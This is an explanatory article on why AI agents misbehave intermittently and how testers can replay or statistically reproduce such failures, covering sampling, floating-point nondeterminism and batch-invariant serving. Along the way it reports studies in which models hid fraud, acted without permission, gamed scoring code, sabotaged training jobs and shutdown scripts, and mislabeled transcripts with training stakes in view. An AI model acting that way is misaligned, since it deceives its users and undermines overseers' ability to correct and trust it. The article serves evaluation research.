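# Reproducing and measuring intermittent misbehavior in AI agents

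## What makes a failure intermittent

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read files, run programs, browse websites or send messages while it works on a task. Misbehavior, such as lying about results or acting without permission, is intermittent when it occurs in some attempts at a task but not in others, although nobody has knowingly changed the task in between. Developers encounter it when they test agents before release. A failure that appears in one attempt out of fifty is easy to miss, and when someone does catch it, it may not appear in the next attempt.

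Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe a typical case in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They placed GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, on the simulated laptop of a fictional founder who was winding up a startup and had moved $35,000 of its money to a personal account. In some attempts the model helped hide the payment from investors, in others it refused, and in others it leaked what it had found in the founder's files and warned the investors without telling the founder.

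### How a model picks a token

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities, and the software running the model uses these probabilities to draw one token at random. The software adds that token to the text, and the model computes the next scores from the longer text.

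Temperature controls how random the draw is. As dylancastillo.co's *Controlling randomness in LLMs* (2025) explains, it rescales the logits before the softmax step. With logit z for each token and temperature T, the probability of token i is

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose the logits of two tokens differ by 2. At temperature 1, the token with the higher logit is about 7 times as likely to be sampled as the other. At 0.5 it is about 55 times as likely, and at 2 less than 3 times. NYU's *Effect of Temperature* illustrates this with the prompt "The sun is shining and the sky is". At 0.1 the model will probably always answer "blue", while at 2.0 it may answer "listening to old radio static". As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

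An algorithm generates the random numbers for the draw, and a number called the seed sets its starting state. The same seed and the same probabilities give the same tokens, but Google Cloud promises only a "best effort" at repeating a response when the user fixes the seed. Identical requests can produce different outputs even at temperature zero. According to NYU, reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, do not accept a temperature setting, so a tester cannot always turn the randomness down.

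### From model to agent

A bare model only produces text and has no memory between calls. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model inside a loop, where the model reads the current state, selects an action, receives the result, and selects again. The scaffold, which many authors call the "harness", is the software that runs the loop, passes on the tool calls and manages the model's memory.

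The loop turns a small random difference into a large one. Every tool result becomes part of the text from which the model computes its next token, so an early random choice that leads the model to open one file rather than another affects everything afterwards. In one attempt at the fraud case, GPT-5.5 sent notices to eleven investors before it opened the folder containing the lawyer's instruction not to send them.

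A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one scenario, which is a fixed task and environment that testers can reuse. The trajectory is the full record of a run, with every message, tool call and tool result in order. A judge, which may be a person or another model, reads the trajectory and decides whether it contains the behavior in question. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the words trial, task, transcript and grader for much the same things. It also cautions that an agent has booked a flight only if the reservation exists in the database, even if the transcript ends with the agent saying it made the booking.

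Testers can start every run from the same state, as *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) did by resetting the business software it tested agents on before each attempt. Runs can still differ after a reset because the model draws its tokens at random. Wiedmann and colleagues varied the instructions, time budget, model and other settings of a coding agent across 432 configurations, and about 54% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts came from repeating the same configuration. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, repeated trials contributed more variance than differences between scenarios on all nine metrics. These results suggest that run-to-run variation can be large, but they measure how well agents perform, and the share for misconduct could be quite different.

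### Misbehavior and ordinary error

An agent can fail a task without misbehaving. *DecepEval* (2026) defines deception as an agent producing false or misleading statements or actions to misrepresent the situation in pursuit of its objectives. Its example is an agent that reports a successful download after a tool call has shown that the file does not exist. An agent that downloads the wrong file and reports success in good faith has made a mistake. The two final messages may be identical, so only the earlier part of the trajectory can distinguish deception from a mistake.

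*SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), which tests for deception in software work, makes this distinction in its scoring. On one of its two task types, judges classed 49.88% of responses as deceptive and only 2.02% as hallucination or lack of ability. For unauthorized actions, the distinction is between an agent that misunderstood its permissions and one that understood them and acted anyway. To tell the two apart, Lynch and colleagues examine what the model appeared to believe, which alternatives it had, and what it wrote in its reasoning. They treat the reasoning with caution because it may not reflect what drove the action.

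Some cases remain ambiguous even after close reading. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, reports that OpenAI's o3 model gamed the scoring code of programming tasks. When METR asked the model ten times whether one such plan matched the user's intention, it answered "no" every time, which looks like knowing misconduct. But on another task, the agent often wrote code to read an answer file that it wrongly believed it had. METR counted these runs as cheating but conceded that trying to read answers that do not exist may not be cheating. An evaluator who decided it was not would report a lower rate of cheating for the same runs.

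### What the misbehavior rate is a rate of

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define the elicitation probability of a prompt as the probability that an output sampled from it shows a given behavior. The idea carries over to agents if one reads "scenario" for prompt and "run" for output. Write p(x) for the elicitation probability of scenario x, and w(x) for the share of runs that use that scenario. The misbehavior rate is then the weighted average

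R = Σ w(x) · p(x)

Each p(x) is defined for one model in one scaffold under one scoring rule. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) defines success rates in the same way and gives a small example of how much the average depends on the task weights. An agent that succeeds with probability 0.2 on three quarters of its tasks and 0.8 on the rest averages 0.35. Swapping the proportions raises the average to 0.65 with no change to the agent.

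In real evaluations, every part of the setup can produce shifts of this kind. GPT-5.5 has deception rates of 2.50% and 44.17% on the two task types of *SWE-DeceptionBench*. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) ran six models through several scaffolds, one of which splits a question among sub-calls and merges the answers. On the same questions about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), that scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 percentage points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, so no single adjustment could have corrected for it. The other two scaffolds hardly changed the pooled results, which shows that changing the scaffold does not always matter. Scoring answers with a keyword search for refusals, instead of a model as judge, would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

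A limit on output length can also make a failure intermittent. In another experiment, Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which a different model had refused an instruction. Claude Opus 4.8 often labeled the refusal as compliance, and its measured mislabeling rate rose from 50.0% to 74.4% when the researchers raised its output limit from 10,000 to 32,000 tokens. The lower limit had been cutting the model off before it reached the wrong label. The researchers also warn against ranking models by their rates, because they tuned each scenario against a few particular models. A low rate for another model may only mean that nobody searched for a version of the scenario that would make it fail.

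### Three patterns behind a mixed result

If an agent misbehaves in 6 of 20 runs, the count alone isn't enough to tell why. The behavior may occur by chance within one fixed scenario, only certain scenarios may provoke it, or an unrecorded condition may have varied between runs.

Repeating a single scenario tests whether a failure depends on chance. Lynch and colleagues ran the fraud scenario 20 times per model, and GPT-5.5 tampered with company records in 13 of its runs. However, another model played the founder and improvised its lines, so the text GPT-5.5 received differed from run to run. The 13 out of 20 result therefore reflects randomness in both models.

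Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* that even a coherent model may vary its behavior, because the prompt is ambiguous or because it has no preference between the options. A mixed result under repetition therefore does not mean that the model has a hidden goal that it occasionally acts on. They cite experiments in which models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish their work. The resistance largely disappeared once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority. The models had apparently interpreted an unclear instruction differently from one sample to the next.

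Even with clearer questions, Graham and colleagues found real instability in some models. When asked 20 times to describe itself, GPT-4.1 took the same position every time, while a version trained on insecure code gave five incompatible identities. A misalignment rate alone does not distinguish a model with a stable bad disposition from one whose character changes between samples. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) tries to capture this difference with the share of a model's error that comes from variance, which is 0 if its errors are fully consistent and 1 if they are all inconsistent. Graham and colleagues dispute this metric, which in some cases gives results that are the opposite of what intuition suggests.

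If only certain scenarios provoke the behavior, repeating a single scenario will not reveal this, so the tester has to compare rates across scenarios. METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs across HCAST, one of its task collections. On one task from another collection, RE-Bench, it cheated in every run. One possible reason is that the RE-Bench tasks let the model read the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have prompted the model to try. An average over both collections would have made the cheating look rare and unpredictable, although it was predictable on that one task.

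Unrecorded conditions are the hardest to spot, because they make two different scenarios look the same. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists timeouts, retries and tool errors among the things that differ from trial to trial, and few results tables record them. The unrecorded condition may also be whether the model treats its situation as a test or as real. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* reports that a model misbehaved less when its output stated that it was in a test than when its output stated that the situation was real.

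Sorting old runs by the suspected condition gives at best a hint of whether it matters. Lynch and colleagues did this for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model that secretly sabotaged a training job. They counted sabotage in 7 of the 12 runs that mentioned a possible test and 4 of the 8 that did not, which doesn't settle whether the condition matters. Deliberately changing the condition while keeping everything else the same gives stronger evidence. In the labeling experiment, the standard prompt told Opus 4.8 that transcripts labeled non-compliant would be used to train future models against such refusals. When the researchers reversed that sentence so that the penalty applied to the other label, mislabeling dropped from 74.4% to 3.3%.

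Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, did something similar with web pages, building two versions of each, one with a manipulative design such as a pre-ticked extra and one without. Over ten attempts per agent and task, the manipulation worked in roughly 60% to 79% of runs, and the unwanted outcome never occurred on the pages without it. In an unlabeled log with equal numbers of runs on each version, an agent would go wrong in 30% to 40% of runs, seemingly at random.

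A controlled change can also rule out a suspected cause. METR added instructions against cheating to one of its tasks and ran the task 20 times with each wording. The instructions made almost no difference, so their absence had not caused the cheating.

### Two agents with the same rate

Two hypothetical agents each misbehave in 1% of all runs. The uniform agent has a 1% chance of misbehaving on each run of any scenario. The concentrated agent misbehaves on every run of 1% of scenarios and never in the others. If a tester runs both agents 100 times on each scenario in a large, representative set, the uniform agent has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of getting through a given scenario without a failure, so about 63% of its scenarios show at least one.

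| | Uniform agent | Concentrated agent |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehavior rate over all runs | 1% | 1% |
| Scenarios with at least one failure in 100 runs | about 63% | 1% |
| Average failures in a scenario that shows any | about 1.6 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

If a user repeats a task that went wrong, the uniform agent will almost certainly behave properly the second time, while the concentrated agent will misbehave again. A developer can study the concentrated agent's bad scenario to find what triggers the failure, but the uniform agent's failures offer no such lead. Jones and colleagues have a measure that distinguishes the two agents, the share of prompts whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold. At a 50% threshold, it is zero for the uniform agent and 1% for the concentrated one.

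One run per scenario cannot distinguish the two agents. Each run on a freshly drawn scenario has a 1% chance of failure for either agent, so 10,000 such runs would yield about 100 failures from each, with no difference in pattern. In Milletarì and Kundu's terms, the total variance of a single outcome is 0.0099 for both agents, but all of it lies within scenarios for the uniform agent and between scenarios for the concentrated agent. Only repeated runs on the same scenarios can separate these two components. However, no number of repeats will produce a failure from the concentrated agent if the set contains none of its bad scenarios, as happens 37% of the time with a random set of 100.

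A single run cannot show whether a behavior is intermittent. A behavior is intermittent in a scenario if its elicitation probability there is strictly between 0 and 1. One bad run rules out 0 and one good run rules out 1, so showing that a behavior is intermittent takes at least one of each from the same starting conditions. Identical results, however many, cannot prove that a behavior is not intermittent. For example, an agent that misbehaves nine times out of ten will misbehave in all of 20 runs about 12% of the time.

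## Why identical requests produce different behavior

### Random sampling

Most deployed models draw their tokens at random, and this alone can change how they respond to the same request. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured the effect on refusals by sending 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labeled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At temperature 1, between 12.6% and 23.6% of the requests got more than one label across the five seeds, depending on the model.

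A request counted as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses shared the most common label. The unstable requests clustered by topic. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89.3% of requests for copyrighted text were unstable, but none of the 15 self-harm requests were. Larsen suggests that safety training gives clear guidance on self-harm, but that the harm in reproducing a copyrighted passage is ambiguous.

Lower temperatures made the labels more consistent, but even at temperature zero, 4.9% to 12.0% of requests got more than one label. The judge caused some of the disagreement by labeling identical responses differently, but the responses also varied. Qwen 2.5 7B produced the same text in all five attempts for only 17.6% of the requests, compared with 73.4% for Llama. Greedy decoding makes no random draw, so the seed cannot have caused this variation, and the logits must have changed between attempts.

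### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers store most fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest after every operation. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. It rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010:

(1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000

1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,010

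A longer sum has more possible results when its numbers are added in different orders. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives an example with eight numbers that should sum to exactly zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals, all within about 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

Language models often run in BF16, a 16-bit format that rounds more coarsely than most. It has 7 bits for a number's significant digits, while FP16 has 10 and the 32-bit FP32 has 23. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) shows how the order of addition can change a result, using the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The next BF16 number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1 after rounding, and adding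 0.0027 to that still gives 1. In FP32 both orders give the same result, although some other sums still differ in their last digits.

### From server load to a flipped token

For every token, a model computes billions of products and adds them up in many separate sums. Routines called kernels do this work on a graphics processor (GPU). A GPU works most efficiently on many things at once, so the server groups several users' requests into a batch, whose size rises and falls with traffic.

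When a batch is large, there are enough sums for every GPU core to work on whole ones. When it is small, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits single sums across several cores and combines the partial results. Both methods are correct in exact arithmetic, but they group the additions differently and so round differently. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes other ways the batch affects a request. Serving software chooses kernels and their settings based on the number of tokens in the batch. The grouping also changes depending on whether the server has cached part of the prompt.

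The same request can therefore get slightly different logits on a quiet server and on a busy one. How much this changes a token's probability depends on the competition. If only two tokens are plausible and their logits differ by d, the first has probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

When rounding raises the log-odds d by 0.1, a probability of 50% becomes 52.5%, but a probability of 99% becomes only 99.1%. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found this pattern when they ran the same prompts 50 times on four types of GPU, varying the other prompts that ran alongside them. Probabilities between about 10% and 90% shifted noticeably, while those near 0% or 100% barely moved, although their logits varied just as much.

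At temperature zero, a shift in token probabilities has no visible effect until it changes which token is most probable. Yuan and colleagues show a case where the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one answer. In another answer to the same question, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the model wrote a different word. Above temperature zero, any shift in the probabilities can change which token a given random number selects, even if no two tokens are nearly tied.

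In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) tested how often such flips happen and how they affect the rest of the output. They ran 350 chat requests one at a time and then again on a loaded server, with 512 tokens of output each. The first few hundred tokens usually matched, and some outputs matched to the end. But after the first different token, the rest of the text diverged almost immediately in most cases, because the model was now continuing from different text.

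### Thread timing or batch size

Thinking Machines Lab argues that the unpredictable order in which a GPU's threads finish is not why language models' outputs vary. That order can determine the order of additions when a kernel uses an "atomic add", which lets each core add its result to a shared total as soon as it is ready, but the lab says the computation that produces a token typically contains no atomic adds. Thread timing is still a common explanation, and Yuan and colleagues give a version of it.

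Its first test multiplies the same two BF16 matrices, each 2,048 by 2,048, a thousand times on a GPU. The result is identical each time, even though many threads work in parallel and every sum involves rounding. A second test multiplies one row by a matrix, first alone and then in a batch of 2,048 rows, and the two results for that row differ by as much as 1,669.25. The numbers in this test are deliberately large, with single products of up to a million, so differences in real models would be much smaller.

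A server that received the same requests in the same batches would therefore return the same outputs. But a user cannot see or control the other requests, so the outputs look random to the user.

Thread timing may still matter for models adapted with LoRA, a method that adds small matrices to a model. The *Batch Invariance* documentation page for vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, mentions replacing atomic adds in the LoRA code. Thinking Machines Lab also notes that some matrix multiplication routines don't give the same result each time.

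To see the effect in a full model, the company prompted Qwen3-235B, a large open model, with "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 distinct completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, ending in "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". After that, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the company used kernels that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. Since only the kernels had changed, this is good evidence that the order of additions caused the variation.

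### Hardware and number formats

Yuan and colleagues tested how much such differences change benchmark scores. They ran four models at temperature zero in 12 configurations, which combined two GPU types, two GPU counts (two or four), and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). The table gives the standard deviation, in percentage points, of accuracy across these configurations on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition math problems.

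| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The top two are reasoning models, which write much longer answers and often have two leading tokens with nearly equal probabilities. The standard deviation of 9.15 points is less alarming than it looks because AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each answer is worth 3.3 points. A model with a 50% chance of solving each problem would show a standard deviation of 9.1 points from chance alone. On MATH500, which is larger, the same model's standard deviation was only 1.04 points in BF16 and 0.12 in FP32. Its wording was far less stable than its score, with over 90% of its BF16 answers to MATH500 diverging at some point between configurations, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

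It is less clear which batch sizes cause the most variation. Yuan and colleagues saw more variation in token probabilities with smaller batches, while Fu and colleagues saw more with larger ones. The two groups used different models and batch sizes, and Fu and colleagues used only one GPU. Testers can't assume that either small or large batches are more stable.

Running everything in FP32 would remove most of the divergence, but it doubles memory use and computing time. Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged with it. More precise arithmetic makes flips rarer but doesn't eliminate them, because the order of the additions still varies.

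### Making the order fixed

The remedy from Thinking Machines Lab is batch invariance, the property that a request's result does not depend on how many other requests are in the batch. Operations that treat each number separately already have it. Three operations that add numbers up need new kernels:

- RMSNorm rescales the numbers passing between a model's layers. The fix is to let one core handle each complete sum, even if other cores are idle.
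- Matrix multiplication needs a single kernel configuration for all batch sizes, which costs about 20% of the speed of the standard library.
- Attention, in which a token draws on the tokens before it, is the hardest. Long texts have to be split across cores, and ordinary kernels choose the number of pieces to suit the load, for example four pieces of 250 tokens for a text of 1,000. A batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of a piece instead, giving three pieces of 256 and one of 232, so the boundaries stay in the same places.

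In the company's own speed test, 1,000 short outputs took 26 seconds with vLLM's default settings and 42 seconds with the new kernels. vLLM has since added a batch-invariant mode that operators can turn on with one setting. In late 2026 the mode was still in beta, but it supported GPUs from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel and a long list of tested models.

SGLang, another open-source serving program, has a similar mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials without the mode and only one with it. The average slowdown was 34.35%. SGLang can also tie each random draw to a seed the user supplies with the request, so outputs are repeatable even above temperature zero.

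In later measurements, the slowdown depended heavily on the workload. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's mode reduced throughput by 24% to 36% when they processed requests in bulk. When only one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable output, all 11 had to use the slow kernels, and throughput fell by 56%. Xin and colleagues, who used larger models on four GPUs, measured delays per output token of 1.59 to 6.34 times the normal value for SGLang's mode and 2.83 to 10.3 times for vLLM's. The highest ratios came from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing.

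Changing the number of GPUs can also change a model's output, even with batch-invariant kernels. When a model is too large or too slow for one GPU, operators often split its matrices across several, and each GPU computes part of a sum. Two GPUs group the additions differently from four, which can change the result. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding et al., 2025) found that changing only the number of GPUs moved Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME'24 by more than 4%. The paper's kernels add numbers in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on, following a fixed tree that gives the same result whether it runs on one GPU or eight.

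Most other remedies are meant to keep the fast kernels. Xin and colleagues noticed that many of these kernels are already batch-invariant, and that outputs vary because the software switches between them as the batch changes. Their system, Detent, fixes the few values that determine which kernel is used. Its median delay was about 10% above normal, but outputs match only as long as the hardware, model and chosen values stay the same. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches so that kernels always receive inputs of the same shape. A large Chinese developer has also adopted batch invariance. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on its open-weight model, describes batch-invariant kernels for both training and serving, with what it calls minimal overhead.

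LLM-42, from Gond and colleagues, lets the server generate tokens the fast way and checks them afterwards. The check recomputes a window of recent tokens, typically 32 to 64, in a batch of fixed shape, so the additions always happen in the same order. If the recomputed tokens match, the server releases them to the user. Otherwise, it keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the recomputed one, discards the rest and continues from there. It also replaces its stored intermediate results with those from the check, since small errors in them could affect later tokens. More than half of the requests never needed a correction.

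Only requests that ask for a repeatable output incur the overhead of the check. With one such request among 11, throughput was 911 tokens per second, compared with 415 in SGLang's deterministic mode and 931 with no guarantee of repeatability. The advantage shrinks as more requests need the check. When every request needed it, Xin and colleagues measured median delays four to five times those of Detent.

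All of these remedies run on the server, so someone testing a model through a company's interface can use them only if the company has turned them on. With them, a tester can also replay a recorded run, provided that everything outside the model can be repeated too.

### The agent loop

An agent may call its model dozens of times in one run, so small differences have many chances to appear. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) studied this with SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. In each task, the agent has to resolve a reported issue, and automated tests check its solution.

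One experiment combined each of three open-weight models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) with two scaffolds. Each combination ran at temperature zero and at the temperature the model's developers recommend, which makes 12 configurations. Every configuration attempted each of the 500 tasks ten times, producing 60,000 trajectories with 1.88 million tool calls in total.

A single pass through the 500 tasks gives the kind of score that developers usually publish. Within a configuration, the highest and lowest of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation was between 0.7 and 1.8 points. For example, Qwen3-32B in one scaffold solved from 21.4% to 26.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature.

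DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on average in the R2E-Gym scaffold, and its scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If it had a 34.4% chance of solving each task, the standard deviation would be 2.1 points. If it always solved the same tasks and always failed the others, the standard deviation would be zero. The actual figure is between the two, so there must have been a good share of tasks that the agent sometimes solved and sometimes failed.

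Setting the temperature to zero clearly did not eliminate the variation in scores. The standard deviation was higher than at the recommended temperature for four of the six pairs of model and scaffold, and the same for the other two. Ten passes are too few to conclude that temperature zero makes scores less stable, because a standard deviation estimated from ten values is uncertain by about a quarter.

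Temperature can also change how many tasks an agent solves. In the simpler scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at zero, while Devstral-2 scored about the same at both. A tester who lowers the temperature to get steadier results may therefore measure behavior that differs from what users will see.

Bjarnason and colleagues also compared trajectories token by token. In the simpler scaffold, two runs of DeepSWE-preview typically diverged at token 5 at temperature 1 and at token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 9 and 32. In both cases, the split came within the first 1% of the trajectory.

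In one pair of runs at temperature zero, for example, Qwen3-32B had to change how Django, a web framework, splits long lists into pages. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. In the first, the model then planned to search for a particular class, while in the second it planned to check Django's source code. The first run searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task. Neither choice of words was a mistake in itself, and a reader could not have predicted from the first 100 tokens alone which run would fail.

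Such variation can easily make one agent look better than another. The table shows Bjarnason and colleagues' calculations of how many benchmark runs each agent needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement at the usual 5% significance level.

| Real improvement | Standard deviation 0.7 points | 1.5 points | 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 passes | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
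| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The number of passes needed grows with the square of the ratio of the standard deviation to the improvement, so detecting an improvement half as large takes about four times as many passes. These figures apply to success rates on this benchmark. A behavior that occurs in one run out of a thousand needs a different calculation.

### Tools, clocks, simulated users and judges

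Because the agents varied even at temperature zero, Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to the servers and the agents' environments. Their experiment does not separate the two. A batch-invariant server would remove only the variation caused by the servers, since an agent also reads text from outside the model, which can differ between runs.

Even a harmless tool can return different text each time it runs. A test program may print how long the tests took, a file listing may show the current time, and a web search may return new results. These differences can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. Timing can also have larger effects. If a slow tool exceeds its time limit in one run, the agent sees an error instead of a result. Testers can avoid much of this by fixing the clock and replaying recorded tool results, as long as the agent makes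 the same calls.

When another model plays the user, as in the fraud scenario of Lynch and colleagues, its sampling and rounding add another source of variation. Zhang and colleagues raise the same concern about teams of agents, where variation in one model can spread to all the others.

The judge can also create apparent variation when it scores the runs. Larsen found 154 requests to which Qwen 2.5 had given five identical responses at temperature zero. The judge, running at its default temperature of 1, assigned mixed labels to 9 of them. For Llama, it did so for only 1 of 643 such requests. Before looking for the cause of an intermittent failure, it makes sense to have the judge score the same trajectory several times.

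### Does server load change the misbehavior rate?

Server load could add randomness to a safety test, changing which runs go wrong but not how many. Or it could make misbehavior more or less frequent, in which case a test on a quiet server would give the wrong rate for a busy one.

For accuracy on math problems, the evidence supports the first possibility. Xin and colleagues gave two models 1,319 school math problems at temperature zero under three levels of load. With SGLang's standard settings, the text of Qwen3-30B's answer changed on 790 problems and its final result changed on 33, but its accuracy at the three load levels was 93.7%, 93.9% and 94.0%. Llama-3.1-70B's final result changed on 16 problems, and its accuracy also stayed within a third of a percentage point. Accuracy was stable because about as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

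Yuan and colleagues sampled answers to AIME'24 problems at temperature 0.7 in six configurations with different batch sizes and GPU counts. The average accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16 had a standard deviation across configurations of 1.7 points with 16 answers per problem and 0.4 points with 64. This drop suggests that the differences were mostly sampling noise, because a real difference in accuracy between configurations would have remained with more samples.

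There are fewer measurements of safety behavior, and the most direct come from *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026), which combines four experiments on small models at temperature zero. The first gave three models harmful requests and ordinary test questions at different batch sizes. Labels changed for 0.51% of the safety items and 0.14% of the others, but this difference overstated how fragile refusals are. Kadadekar read 63 of the changed cases and found that only 17 were real changes in behavior. Most of the rest were refusals in different words that the automatic scoring had misread. The corrected rate was about 0.16%.

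In a larger experiment with 15 models, safety labels changed about as often as other labels, which did not confirm that refusals are more fragile. Between 0% and 2.39% of safety labels changed, depending on the model. The models whose text changed most under batching also had the most changed refusals. Overall, batching made these models slightly more cautious, with 159 responses switching from compliance to refusal and 81 switching the other way.

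The third experiment varied which other requests were in the batch. It found no overall effect, but 28 of the 31 changes that had a direction were toward unsafe behavior. That imbalance is hard to attribute to chance, and it is in the opposite direction to the larger experiment's result. However, Kadadekar could confirm that the requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases. The experiment could also detect only changes of about 4.7 percentage points or more, so it could easily have missed a rise in unsafe responses from 1% to 5%, which would matter a great deal in a release decision.

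In the last experiment, Kadadekar tested the cause by rerunning 55 items whose labels had changed earlier. With vLLM's standard kernels, 22 labels changed, and with the batch-invariant kernels, none did. Rounding can therefore affect whether a small model refuses a harmful request, at least for requests near the refusal boundary. It is unclear whether rounding changes the overall refusal rate, because the direction of the effect differed between experiments.

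Larsen and Kadadekar count different things, so Larsen's figure of 4.9% to 12.0% at temperature zero is not directly comparable to Kadadekar's 0.16%. Larsen counts a request if any of five responses gets a different label, including a change from refusal to partial compliance, and no person checked the changes. Larsen also did not compare different loads, so the figure does not show whether the rate depends on load.

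None of these experiments involved an agent that could lie about its work or act without permission, and no published study appears to measure how server load affects the rate of such behavior. Based on the results for math and refusals, it seems unlikely that rounding has a large effect. Load could still matter in other ways. For example, a busy server responds slowly, and an agent that runs into time limits may be more likely to cut corners or claim to have finished work that it hasn't.

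Repeating a test at temperature zero on the same quiet server is a poor way to measure how often an agent misbehaves. If each request is alone in its batch and the tools return the same text, all 100 runs may be identical. They then amount to a single observation, and a failure that occurs only at other batch sizes will not appear. To measure the rate that users will encounter, a tester has to run the agent at the temperature and under the range of loads it will have in use.

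## Exact replay and statistical reproduction

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) disclosed that AI agents had targeted real people and organizations on the live internet during a test. The institute had run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of the runs an agent took unauthorized action. To reproduce such a failure, investigators could try to regenerate one of the 10 runs exactly, or they could repeat the challenge many times and count how often unauthorized actions occur.

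Exact replay means regenerating a recorded run token for token. If it succeeds, investigators know their record contains everything that determined the run. They can then change one input and see whether the failure disappears. But a one-in-a-million run replays as faithfully as a common one, so a replay doesn't show how often the misbehavior occurs.

Statistical reproduction means showing in fresh runs that a behavior recurs at a measurable rate. The agent may use different words and take a different route each time. A successful reproduction shows that the original failure was not a one-off, but it does not explain what caused the failure in that particular run.

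### What an exact replay requires

To replay an agent's run, a tester needs to fix or record everything that can affect the choice of a token:

- the exact weights and number format, since a newer version under the same name may behave differently
- the serving software and its libraries, and the type and number of GPUs
- the temperature, other sampling settings and the seed of every request
- batch-invariant inference, so that other requests cannot change the result
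- the system prompt, the tool descriptions and every tool result, including errors and timestamps
- every message from a simulated user
- the scaffold's version and any random choices it makes

A seed is not enough for exact replay if requests in a batch share a random number generator, because each request's draws then depend on the others. LMSYS describes how SGLang avoids this. SGLang's sampler adds noise from the Gumbel distribution to each logit and picks the token with the highest total, which selects each token with exactly its softmax probability. A hash function computes the noise from the seed, so the same input and seed always give the same token.

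*Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training* (Hu, Huang and colleagues) describes a similar effort for verl, a reinforcement learning library. Its deterministic mode also fixes the order in which the server schedules requests and which copy of the model handles each one. This typically lowers throughput by 10% to 30%. The mode doesn't work for agents that use tools over several turns, because tool calls take a different amount of time in each run and requests therefore reach the server in a different order.

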